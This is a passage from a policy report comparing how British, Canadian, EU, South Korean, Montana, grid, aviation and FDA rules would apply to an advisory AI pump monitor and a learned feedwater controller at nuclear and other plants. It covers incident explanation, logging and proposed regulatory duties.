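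This section uses the same two test cases as the discussion of NRC rules. The pump monitor only advises staff, while the learned feedwater controller moves valves.

| Rules | Binding? | Who checks? | Must anyone explain an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear licence conditions | Yes | The nuclear regulator | The owner must investigate incidents |
| Canadian nuclear regulations | Yes | The nuclear regulator | The owner must report the probable cause of certain events |
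| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From December 2027 | The supplier, then national authorities | The supplier must investigate serious incidents |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | The science ministry | The supplier must plan how to explain outputs, where technically feasible |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | Nobody named | No |
| International guidance on operational technology | No | Nobody | No |
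| North American grid standards | Yes | The grid reliability body | Owners must report certain events, but not their root causes |

### Britain: the owner makes the case

British nuclear law mostly sets out what a plant's owner must achieve and lets the owner choose how. The central duty is to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means the owner must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

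A measure that removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident doing £10 million of harm prevents £300,000 of expected harm over 30 years. The owner has to adopt it if it costs £200,000, and even if it costs £600,000, the owner can reject it only by arguing that paying twice the benefit is grossly disproportionate. With a learned system, the most important number in this calculation is often missing, because nobody knows how much the system changes the chance of an accident.

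Inspectors can often avoid such calculations by comparing a plant with "relevant good practice", meaning established controls and standards. ONR, the British regulator, published a policy on this in 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the policy describes good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. There is little established practice for AI. British regulators acknowledged this after their first AI trial, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, and in April 2026 ONR still described good practice for AI as emerging. An owner who wants to use AI therefore has to argue much of the case from first principles.

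Every nuclear site licence carries 36 conditions that set detailed, binding requirements. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces them. None of the conditions mentions AI, but several would apply to the two tools.

Condition 28 requires a maintenance schedule that sets the interval between tests of any equipment that may affect safety. A monitor that only adds information would not require a change to the schedule. If the owner wanted the monitor to replace a pump's three-monthly test, the owner would have to change the schedule, and would need ONR's agreement if ONR had approved that part.

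Condition 22, which covers modifications, would apply to the feedwater controller. The owner must classify each modification by its safety significance and document why it is safe. ONR can require its consent before any stage of the work and can order the work to stop. The licence defines a modification as any alteration to plant, processes or safety cases, so retraining the controller would probably count as one.

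Condition 23 requires a safety case that identifies the plant's operating limits, and condition 27 forbids operation unless suitable safety devices are connected and working. Under condition 26, suitably qualified and experienced people must control and supervise any operation that may affect safety. This rules out an unsupervised controller, but it doesn't specify how closely a person must watch one that makes an adjustment every second.

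### Who explains an error in Britain

Condition 7 requires the owner to have adequate arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents. In its guide for inspectors, reissued in October 2026, ONR expects reports to identify direct and root causes, similar past incidents and corrective actions. Inspectors should also check that an investigation has not named human error as the root cause without examining what led to the error. If an engineer followed a wrong recommendation from the pump monitor, a report that blamed only the engineer would not meet ONR's expectations.

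The guide also covers near misses that could have been serious under slightly different circumstances, which matters for AI because people will catch many of its errors before they cause harm. Under the guide, owners should look for patterns among minor events and use what they learn to update the safety case. But the guide is not mandatory. Its list of report contents also omits the model version and the inputs the model received, so an owner could include everything on the list and still be unable to rerun the model.

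The licence is stricter about keeping records. Condition 6 requires owners to preserve the records they make under the licence for 30 years, or another period that ONR approves. If staff use the monitor's output to decide on maintenance, that output should become part of the record, though the model itself might not.

The British government's five principles for AI also include "appropriate transparency and explainability". The principles guide regulators but are not law, and ONR (2024) set out how its approach fits them. In research for ONR, Adelard says that explainability still needs to be defined for nuclear operations. It questions, for example, whether a language model's written chain of reasoning shows how the model actually reached its answer or only gives people steps they can follow.

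### What the British trials tested

ONR's latest AI trial ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and included the weld inspection and waste sorting projects described earlier. Participants organized their discussions around a mock safety argument with three claims:

- The requirements for the system are defined well enough.
- The system meets them at the start.
- The system will go on meeting them.

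It would have been hard to support the first claim for the NRC's experimental pump monitor, because its developers had not included the heat exchanger leak among the faults it had to find. The third claim applies to drifting sensors and retraining. ONR concluded that owners need a way to decide which changes require full retesting, since repeating every test after every small change would be wasteful.

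The trial also covered a tool for Sellafield, the nuclear waste site in north-west England. Workers there have to judge how far to fill storage containers with radioactive sludge, which depends partly on how runny the sludge is. The tool would film drops of sludge, measure how they deform and give the operator a number for runniness. The preliminary target is to characterize at least two drops correctly in every set of three.

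If the tool is right about each drop with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of meeting that target in one set is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

At 80 per cent accuracy per drop, a set of three drops gives about 90 per cent. But three drops filmed in the same bad light could all mislead the tool, making the set no more reliable than a single drop. In a goal-setting system, the owner proposes a target like this and has to defend it. Sellafield has estimated that better knowledge of its sludge could save £100 million to £500 million, so the owner has a strong incentive to find a target the regulator will accept.

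ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing rules. This finding is credible but narrow, because both projects used models that analyse images and don't change after training. ONR stressed that the report is not a formal regulatory position. It also concluded that goal-setting regulation accommodates AI better than rules-based systems, whose standards take time to mature. However, ONR was judging its own system, and the trial did not test a rules-based alternative.

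Suppliers may resist sharing training data or performance figures to protect their intellectual property, but the plant's owner remains legally accountable for errors and must know enough to challenge the supplier. ONR also suggests that owners start with strict controls and relax them as they gain operating experience. This approach suits the pump monitor, which could run alongside the old tests for several years before the owner dropped any of them.

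### Grading the two tools

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes a way for ONR to decide how much assurance a tool needs. One scale grades risk by autonomy, as low for tools that inform or advise, medium for those with limited control, and high for fully autonomous ones. A second scale combines the effect of a failure with how easily people or conventional monitors would notice it.

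| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures easy to detect** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Failures hard to detect** | Low | Medium | High |

The second scale can unexpectedly rank the pump monitor as riskier than the feedwater controller. If the controller opens a valve too far, the water level changes and the crew can see it on independent gauges. But if the monitor wrongly reports that a pump is healthy, nothing visible happens until the pump is needed. If both errors had a minor effect on safety, the controller's risk would be low and the monitor's would be medium.

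Adelard gives predictive maintenance as an example of minimal risk, and a controller with hard limits on its outputs as one of higher but bounded risk. A pump monitor used for predictive maintenance poses little risk while staff keep testing the pump, but much more once they rely on it to skip tests.

Adelard expects progress to be slow. Its plan has three overlapping phases, and it places the British nuclear industry early in the first, which is to identify gaps. AI in control rooms belongs to the third phase, three to ten years away. Adelard's recommendations are research recommendations, so an owner can't treat a "low" grade as permission.

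ONR is also changing its own guidance. In June 2026 it issued new guidance on safety cases. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), this is meant to restore them to their original purpose as a practical tool for managing risk. ONR has also revised its Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases. The consultation closed on 18 September, and Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated Safety Assessment Principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. ONR (2026) disclosed that it had used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the new text.

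### Canada and the international position

Canada also relies largely on performance goals. Its regulator, the CNSC, requires a separate licence for each stage of a plant's life, from preparing the site to decommissioning, according to MLT Aikins' *Canada's nuclear regulatory framework*. The CNSC appears to have no binding rule specific to AI, so the monitor and the controller would go through the same licensing and change controls as other equipment.

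Canadian regulations are more explicit than Britain's licence conditions about explaining events. After certain events, the licensee must file a full report that includes the probable cause, within 21 days unless the licence sets another period. Because the cause need only be probable, a licensee using a learned controller could report that it most likely responded to a drifting sensor, without explaining the network's internal calculations. The licensee could support this by replaying the event with a corrected reading.

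Two CNSC projects have looked at AI or new technologies in general, but neither created a requirement. The CNSC commissioned a 225,000-dollar study, which ran from February 2021 to April 2023, of the information needed to show that AI is safe in licensed activities. Baskey and Moss (2026) presented a CNSC method for ranking 30 new technologies by factors such as nuclear relevance and commercial viability, so that the regulator can prepare for the most pressing ones first.

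Canada's own history shows the main weakness of goal-setting. At Darlington, the owner built its shutdown software before it and the regulator had agreed on what evidence would be enough, and then paid for the delay. Trials like ONR's could prevent a repeat if they reveal such disagreements before construction. But ONR has so far funded its trials through competitive government grants, so it can't always run one when an owner needs it.

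France and China appear to have no binding rules written for AI in nuclear plants. A French ministerial order of 2012 requires operators to report significant events and analyse their technical, human and organizational causes. These would include any error by a learned system that contributed to the event. A Chinese government plan of September 2025 promotes AI across the energy industry, including nuclear power, but it is an industrial policy and sets no test for licensing a learned controller.

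The IAEA published guidance on AI for the nuclear industry in 2025, and in April 2026 it was preparing a second document on AI's implications for safety and security. Its technical documents don't bind plant owners unless a national regulator adopts them.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 applies across industries. It places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", which here is the plant.

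An annex to the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

The Act's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe these components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count.

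By that description, a monitor that warns of a failing cooling pump could be a safety component. Read literally, the recital would leave out the feedwater controller, even though it moves valves, because a plant can't run without some control of its feedwater. But the definition itself supports including the controller, since its failure could endanger people, and a recital can't override an article. Suppliers of controllers would therefore be unwise to rely on the recital.

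Another provision might exempt the monitor. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The supplier makes this judgement and must document it. A supplier could argue that its monitor only does preparatory work for an engineer's assessment, but that argument would be weak if engineers routinely accepted the monitor's output without checking the pump.

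### Are nuclear plants covered?

The annex does not mention nuclear power. Nuclear plants supply electricity, so the entry could cover some of their AI systems, but two features of European law make this uncertain.

The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. A recital to that directive excludes the specifically nuclear parts of a power plant from what it counts as electricity generation. Nuclear safety also has its own European treaty, Euratom, which the treaties behind the AI Act can't override. The AI Act might therefore cover monitoring software on a pump that cools the generator but not the same software on a reactor coolant pump.

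No court appears to have decided the point. Research reactors and waste stores are even less likely to come under the entry, because they supply no electricity. National nuclear licences apply in every case, whether or not the Act adds duties to them.

### Oversight, logs and incidents under the Act

The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires measures to help them stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. The plant must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

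The system must also record events automatically throughout its life, and the supplier and the plant must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months would have been enough for the 2003 blackout, when engineers found the software fault in about eight weeks. It could be too short for a pump monitor. If the monitor misses a hidden fault in a standby pump that staff test only once a year, the logs may be gone before anyone discovers the error. The Act requires the logs to cover events that help to identify risks, which may not include every input needed to rerun the model.

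Suppliers must report serious incidents to the national authority. The deadlines run from when the supplier, or in some cases the plant, learns of the incident.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

A supplier could argue that a blackout that disrupted millions of lives was not "irreversible", and so need not be reported, if it ended two days later with the grid intact. Deaths or serious property damage would still require a report. A near miss would not, so British guidance covers more of the errors a plant could learn from.

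After a serious incident, the supplier must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is one of the Act's most useful provisions for learned systems, because retraining the model could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that high-risk AI has influenced, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure. A household that lost power because of a learned controller could not use it.

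Suppliers of high-risk AI for critical infrastructure assess their own systems against the Act's requirements before use, and no independent body has to approve them. National market surveillance authorities can inspect the documents and order corrections later. A British owner, by contrast, would often have to satisfy ONR before switching on the controller.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The duties will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI built into products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and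 guidelines first. A shortage of AI standards has also slowed nuclear regulators.

A system already on the market by the new date will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption could discourage improvements, because a plant could avoid the duties by leaving an old model unchanged.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law is clearer about nuclear power. The English text from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas, including the supply of energy and the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities. The nuclear entry applies whether or not a facility supplies electricity, so it can cover a research reactor or a fuel store that the European list probably misses.

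To count as high-impact, a system in a listed area must also have the potential for a significant effect. The feedwater controller probably qualifies, but the pump monitor is doubtful, especially if staff make the final decision. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the science ministry reportedly treated human involvement in the decision as a reason not to classify a system as high-impact. That reading gives a lot of weight to a person's presence, but the clinicians in the hospital experiment became less accurate with biased advice even though they made the final decisions.

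Suppliers of high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, arrangements for human supervision, and documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. They must also prepare a plan to explain, as far as technically feasible, the system's final results, the main criteria behind them, and the data used to train it.

This law comes closer than the others compared here to requiring an explanation of a learned system's output, but it has two weaknesses. First, the phrase "as far as technically feasible" lets a supplier give a poor explanation of an opaque network if no better one exists. Second, explaining outputs in general is different from finding the cause of an error. If a supplier listed the sensors that most influence a controller's commands, an investigator would still not know whether a sensor, the training data or a recent update had caused a particular bad command.

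The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. A utility that buys a controller for its own plant may count only as a user. The supplier would then have the legal duties while the utility had most of the operating records, and a good explanation would need input from both.

The nuclear regulator's rules may take precedence in practice, because the implementing decree lets companies satisfy the Act by meeting similar obligations in other laws. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) lists the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission among the bodies it consulted about this. The arrangement avoids duplicate paperwork, but it would weaken the duty to explain if a general nuclear requirement counted as equivalent without covering training data or the reasons for an output.

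The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a utility or a large AI supplier and a much weaker incentive than a nuclear regulator's power to keep a reactor shut down. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

### Montana's duty to write a policy

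American states have begun to pass their own laws on AI in infrastructure. The clearest example is Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which mainly limits government. Under the act, state and local restrictions on the lawful private use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest.

One section says that when a "critical" AI system controls all or part of an infrastructure facility, the organization using it must develop a reasonable risk management policy. In developing the policy, the organization must consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

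The duty starts after the system is deployed, and the Act gives no deadline, so an operator could start using a learned controller before considering its risks. The Act names no body to check the policy, sets no specific penalty for lacking one, and doesn't require anyone to report or explain an error. It also appears to misnumber one of the standards it recommends, citing ISO/IEC 4200 instead of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

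The original bill was much stricter. It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The introduced text (Montana Legislature, 2025) also required a fallback for running the facility without AI, and a policy that operators would review and test every year. Legislators removed these requirements. They were the parts of the bill most likely to limit harm from an error nobody understood, because a tested fallback works whatever caused the error.

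Montana has no nuclear power plant, but coal-fired stations also have pumps and feedwater valves. The duty almost certainly wouldn't cover the pump monitor, because the monitor doesn't control anything. The Act also excludes AI used for narrow procedural tasks or for preparing an assessment, in wording very close to the European exemptions.

It is harder to tell whether the controller is a critical AI system. The Act defines such a system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but never defines that phrase. Other American AI laws use it for decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan or a job. A company could therefore argue that opening a valve isn't a consequential decision in this sense, even though it has consequences.

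The rest of the Act may also make stronger state rules harder to adopt. It recognizes a compelling interest in ensuring that facilities have a risk management policy. A state agency that wanted to require event logs or yearly shutdown tests might have to show that these were necessary and that nothing less restrictive would work, though it could make a good argument from public safety.

A 2024 California law requires the state's emergency services office to analyse the risks that generative AI poses to the state's critical infrastructure. The law does not require operators such as water companies to explain why their software failed.

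### Guidance on operational technology

The most detailed advice for infrastructure outside nuclear power concerns operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with other American agencies and partners from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following the document is voluntary, and nobody checks whether companies do.

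The agencies' guidance has four principles: understand AI and its risks, decide whether AI suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies warn about models that become less accurate as conditions change, outputs that people can't explain, and operators losing their manual skills. They advise strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions.

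The agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI standing access back in. As with the NRC's cybersecurity rule, the pump monitor fits this arrangement but the learned controller doesn't, because it has to send commands into the network. The controller's owner would need strict limits on its commands, a person able to intervene, and a tested way to operate without the AI.

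This advice is close to what Montana removed from its bill, and it is better engineering advice than the state's final law. But a small water utility with two technicians can ignore it, or may never have heard of it. A regulator or an insurer could make parts of it binding by writing them into a licence or a policy.

### The electric grid

Grid operators in the United States and much of Canada have binding reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), successor to the council that investigated the 2003 blackout, writes them. In the United States, a federal energy regulator approves the standards, and NERC and its regional bodies audit companies against them. US fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

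NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations discusses uses and risks but imposes no duties. NERC's binding standards, like the NRC's rules, apply to AI through the equipment and the task. For example, large power stations must keep a record of the software on important control computers and authorize changes to it. Retraining an AI controller at a gas-fired station would probably count as a software change. The cybersecurity standards exempt systems that the NRC regulates, so a nuclear plant's feedwater controller would normally stay under the NRC's rules.

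The grid standards require less explanation of errors. Companies must report certain events, generally within 24 hours, but the reporting standard does not require them to identify a root cause. NERC runs a separate, voluntary programme that analyses events in depth and circulates the lessons. The authorities would almost certainly investigate a major blackout anyway, but if a learned system misled an operator during a smaller event, the only record might be a short report that doesn't mention the software.

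In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that their alarms had stopped. Since 2018, NERC has required grid operators to have a separate monitor that warns them when the alarm system fails. The standard doesn't mention AI, but the monitor works whether the alarm system uses hand-written code or a trained model, and it can warn operators before anyone understands the fault.

But that monitor only detects an alarm system that has stopped working. If a company added a learned filter to hide minor alarms during a storm, the filter could wrongly hide the alarm showing that a major line had disconnected. The monitor would not report a failure because the alarm system would still be running, and the operators would again see no warning. The standard does not require anyone to test how often such a filter hides important alarms.

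## Proposals for new rules and the case against them

A regulator could address a gap like the untested alarm filter with a binding rule or guidance, or leave it to companies. Regulators, industry bodies and critics disagree about which approach should apply to AI in nuclear plants.

### Who wants what

The NRC comes close to the view that existing rules are enough. It evaluates AI tools within the activities it already oversees rather than regulating AI as a standalone technology, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*. But it also thinks more guidance may help in places. An analyst at the research firm Gartner came closer to fully defending the status quo. Asked whether unregulated AI in nuclear power was a concern, he replied "No, that's the simple answer", according to Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*.

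Most of the organizations involved prefer existing rules plus guidance. Slider and Voelsing (2025), presenting the Nuclear Energy Institute's position in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, call for a flexible, graded framework because plants use many kinds of AI in very different ways. They report hundreds of uses, many outside NRC requirements, and expect the first applications for approval to involve image recognition and pattern-finding, with generative AI coming later.

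Oak Ridge's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* also favoured guidance over new regulations, as the best way to encourage AI without adding regulatory uncertainty. The NRC's working group ranked both new rulemaking and making no change among its less desirable options. According to the NEA, the regulators, plant owners and developers in the RegLab exercise recommended guidance on good practice, including better training and common ways of labelling data.

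Steve Saunders, a communications analyst, makes the bluntest call for binding rules in his opinion columns. He exaggerates when he claims that the United States, unlike other nuclear powers, hasn't updated its rules for AI. Britain, Canada, France and China also appear to have no binding rules written for AI in nuclear plants. His better argument, in a later column for Fierce Network, is that AI learns, changes and fails differently from conventional software, so safety-critical AI needs safety-critical regulation. He welcomes research on AI by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but fears the effect of a proposed 8 per cent budget cut and the loss of nearly 200 posts. A smaller NRC would also have trouble enforcing any new rule.

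A few critics want to ban AI from some tasks. The AI Now Institute's proposed ban covers permitting documents but not plant controls. American and allied cybersecurity agencies strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, but their advice is voluntary. No regulator or major research body appears to have proposed a legal ban on machine-learning systems in reactor protection. Such a ban would change little today, because no American plant appears to have applied to use such a system.

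Almost everyone in this dispute would accept a demanding review of a controller built with machine learning. In practice, they disagree about advisory tools that a plant can install without prior approval.

### Duties that leave a trail

**A public register** would list each AI tool at a plant, its version, the equipment it concerns and any checks staff have dropped because of it. If a model turned out to be faulty, the NRC could quickly find every plant that used it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly suggests that they start by identifying where AI is already used in safety-related work.

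NRC inspectors could check entries in the register of AI tools during ordinary visits. If each of the 94 American reactors had 50 tools and each entry took two hours a year to maintain, the register would take 9,400 hours a year, or about five full-time jobs. It would be little more than paperwork if plants listed product names but left out which checks they had dropped. The public version would also have to omit details that could help an attacker.

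**Recorded inputs and versions** would let investigators reproduce an error. Storage is almost free for a small pump monitor, but a camera system that saved a one-megabyte image every second would fill about 32 terabytes a year. To save space, a plant might keep only the data from around each alarm, but it would then have no data to examine when the system missed a fault and raised no alarm.

An inspector could check the records by picking a past date and asking the plant to reproduce that day's output. Without such checks, the plant might keep an archive that nobody can use. The duty could also improve on current practice. In slides published with those of Iyengar, the software company Metroscope says the trail behind today's manual decisions about alerts is hard to audit.

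**Reporting AI-related events** would show how often AI contributes to trouble, which nobody can now count. But if every false alarm were reportable, a tool that checked a pump hourly and gave a false alarm 1 per cent of the time would generate about 88 reports a year. It would be better to require a report only when an AI error affected a decision about equipment important to safety, or when the AI missed a fault in such equipment.

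The least burdensome version of this duty would add one question to the NRC's event form: "Which AI tools were monitoring this equipment, and what did they report?" This is easier to answer and harder to evade than "Did AI contribute?", which invites an automatic "no" from someone who never looked into it. NRC staff could compare a sample of the answers with the plant's own problem reports.

**Supplier access for investigators** would apply to models that a plant can't open or rerun by itself. The plant would need a contract giving investigators confidential access to the exact model, its settings and the history of its training data. Suppliers would probably charge more, and some might refuse to sell. The plant could test this access once a year by having the supplier restore an old version and rerun a known case. A contract that covers only "relevant documentation" would look compliant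 but might not include the model.

Giving regulators access to plant data and models can also make it less clear who is responsible. ANS reports that RegLab participants thought live plant data could help regulators but might shift legal responsibility or regulatory expectations. The same could happen if a regulator examined a model before an accident and raised no objection.

### Duties that test or restrict the model

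**Approval of model changes** guards against retraining that fixes one problem but creates another. The NRC could approve changes to the most important tools, and plant engineers who didn't work on the update could approve the rest. The main drawback would be delay. If a supplier updated a monitor every month and each approval took 60 days, the plant would always be about two versions behind. Approval becomes a formality if the approver confirms that the supplier attached a test report but doesn't check what the tests covered.

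**Independent testing** is meant to address the problem of developers choosing tests that are too easy. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor detects at least 99 per cent of cases of one fault, a laboratory must run 299 trials without a miss. Testing for twenty faults would take 5,980 trials, or about 100 hours on a simulator at one minute per trial.

Building realistic faults would cost much more than running them. The laboratory would also have to keep some of the faults secret, or suppliers could train their models on the test. A certificate would be worth little if it covered a version that the plant no longer uses. The NRC could check the laboratory's methods and compare the version on the certificate with the one in use.

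**Limits by consequence** would restrict AI according to the harm an error could do. A search assistant might need no limit, while a learned system might never be allowed to serve as the only means of shutting down a reactor. The NRC could write such limits into a licence and inspect them like any other condition. If a limit were too strict, the plant would lose some of the benefits of AI. A plant could also evade a limit by calling a tool "advisory" even though its staff follow every recommendation.

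### Duties that concern people

**A required level of operator understanding** would address both blind trust and blanket distrust. Staff using a pump monitor, for example, need to know which sensors it uses, which faults its developers tested, and which independent reading would expose a wrong answer, but not the numbers inside its network. In their mock review, Vilim and colleagues used a scale that similarly grades transparency by the accuracy of the user's mental model.

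Trainers could show staff ten simulated faults and ask which ones the AI monitor would miss. The NRC could review the results for licensed operators. A four-hour course for 200 people would take 800 hours of staff time for each tool. A quiz on the definition of a neural network would be easier to mark but would not show whether staff could catch an error.

The duty should extend beyond the control room. TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one central location, according to the NRC's summary of its May 2026 meeting on condition monitoring. At the same meeting, Curtiss-Wright, which supplies monitoring software, said the problems of such remote centres included poor communication, lack of follow-up and not knowing what the plant was doing. An analyst who doesn't know that a crew has just switched pumps could mistake a normal change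 for a fault.

**Practice without AI** would slow the loss of skill that worried RegLab participants. A plant could switch off the AI monitor for a shift, or have engineers diagnose a simulated fault from raw readings. Aviation professionals in an EASA survey were also concerned about losing skills, and a clear majority wanted stronger regulation and oversight, according to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*.

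The exercises would require staff time and the upkeep of manual instruments and procedures. Inspectors could watch an exercise and compare how long diagnoses take from year to year. Staff could attend every exercise and still gain little skill if everyone knew about it in advance and it used the same blocked filter each time.

### European aviation's proposed rules

The EU is developing binding rules for AI in aviation, an industry that already has its own safety regulator, EASA. The AI Act amended the main aviation safety regulation, and EASA is working out the details. In November 2025 it published draft specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA says it expects them to maintain the current level of safety and to benefit innovation and efficiency.

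AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) calls the draft the first part of a two-stage proposal. This part prepares for requirements on AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The second part, due in 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA still described the specifications as a proposal in September 2026.

EASA sorts AI into four levels by its relationship with the user. The nuclear examples are illustrations.

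| EASA level | Role of the AI | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts archived sensor data |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Pump monitor |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Learned feedwater controller |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Controller for an unattended reactor |

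These numbers don't match the NRC's scale, where Level 0 means no AI at all.

Developers would have to declare an operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. They would then need evidence that it performs safely in those conditions, including evidence of its robustness and the quality of its training data. They would also have to control versions of the system and monitor its performance once it is in use. For the NRC's experimental pump monitor, the domain would be steady full power with six known pump faults. Declaring this would make it obvious that heat exchanger leaks and reduced power were outside the domain.

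The most useful idea for nuclear plants is to base scrutiny of a tool on how much people rely on it. According to EASA, a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without verifying it this way, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A pump monitor would face little scrutiny while staff kept testing the pump, and much more once they stopped. The approach would also cover tools that are described as advisory but whose advice everyone follows.

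An inspector could look at how often staff reject a tool's advice, but no rejections in 500 recommendations might mean that nobody checks or that the tool was right every time. To tell which, the inspector would have to see whether staff had recorded independent measurements before they agreed.

Some of aviation's approach does not transfer to nuclear plants. Aviation authorities approve a design that airlines then fly in large numbers. A fleet of 500 identical airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, provides 1.5 million hours of experience with one model. Ten similar reactors running all year provide fewer than 90,000 hours, and their pumps and sensors may still differ. Approval of a monitor at one plant would therefore be weaker evidence for approving it at the next. EASA says that authorities need not copy its model unchanged.

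### Changes agreed in advance for medical devices

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme for AI devices that change after they go on sale. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan cover:

- the changes it intends to make
- how it will develop, validate and introduce them
- what effects they could have

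The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a separate authorization for each one, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The FDA's recommendations aren't binding, but a 2022 law lets the agency approve such plans. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

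A plan for a nuclear pump monitor might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | Retraining on new data from the same sensors |
| Changes not covered | Different sensors, a new type of network or a higher alarm threshold |
| Tests | 299 simulated cases of each listed fault, with no misses |
| Introduction | Thirty days running alongside the old version, which staff can restore within an hour |
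| Possible effects | How long a missed fault could go unnoticed before the next manual test |

Every update should be compared with the version that the regulator originally reviewed. If the plan instead let each update do one percentage point worse than the one before, a monitor that started by detecting 95 per cent of faults could detect only 83 per cent after 12 monthly updates without breaking the plan.

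This approach would suit American nuclear rules fairly well. An owner could evaluate the whole plan once under 10 CFR 50.59 and later show only that each update stayed within it. But the FDA deals with the manufacturer, while the NRC mainly deals with the plant's owner, so the owner would need a contract binding the supplier to the plan.

The bigger difference is that nuclear plants would get much less feedback. A hospital tool might read 10,000 chest X-rays a year, including 500 that show pneumonia, and doctors will confirm many of those cases within days. If each of the 94 American reactors had two pumps of the same type, and each pump developed a hidden fault once in ten years, there would be only about 19 faults a year nationwide. A bad update could therefore stay in service for years before real faults revealed it. Nuclear plants would have to depend much more on simulated faults and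 on sharing results.

### Do new rules age, delay and duplicate?

AI rules can go out of date. In November 2025, before the AI Act's high-risk duties had begun to apply, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and the aviation regulation. The draft that EASA (2026) released in June expands its technical guidance to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human user may not be present. A binding rule that listed the techniques of 2024 would already have gaps.

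But the objection applies mainly to rules that name a technique. A duty to keep a copy of the version of a system that was running on a given day can apply to a decision tree, a language model or something not yet invented. EASA's proposed requirements are also technology-independent, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

Regulators can leave technical details to standards, which are easier to revise than rules. Iyengar's slides describe a faster way for the NRC to endorse standards for some advanced reactors. The NRC would issue a guide directly and skip public comment if the standard was uncontroversial. This would save time but remove a chance for outsiders to spot a mistake. There are also few AI standards to endorse for now, an NRC data scientist said at a 2025 event, according to Nextgov.

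Delay is a more serious objection, because a good monitor can prevent accidents. EASA acknowledges that some AI provides a safety benefit that conventional methods can't. Suppose a monitor would prevent one serious pump failure in every 100 years of reactor operation. Keeping it out of 94 reactors for two years would allow about two preventable failures.

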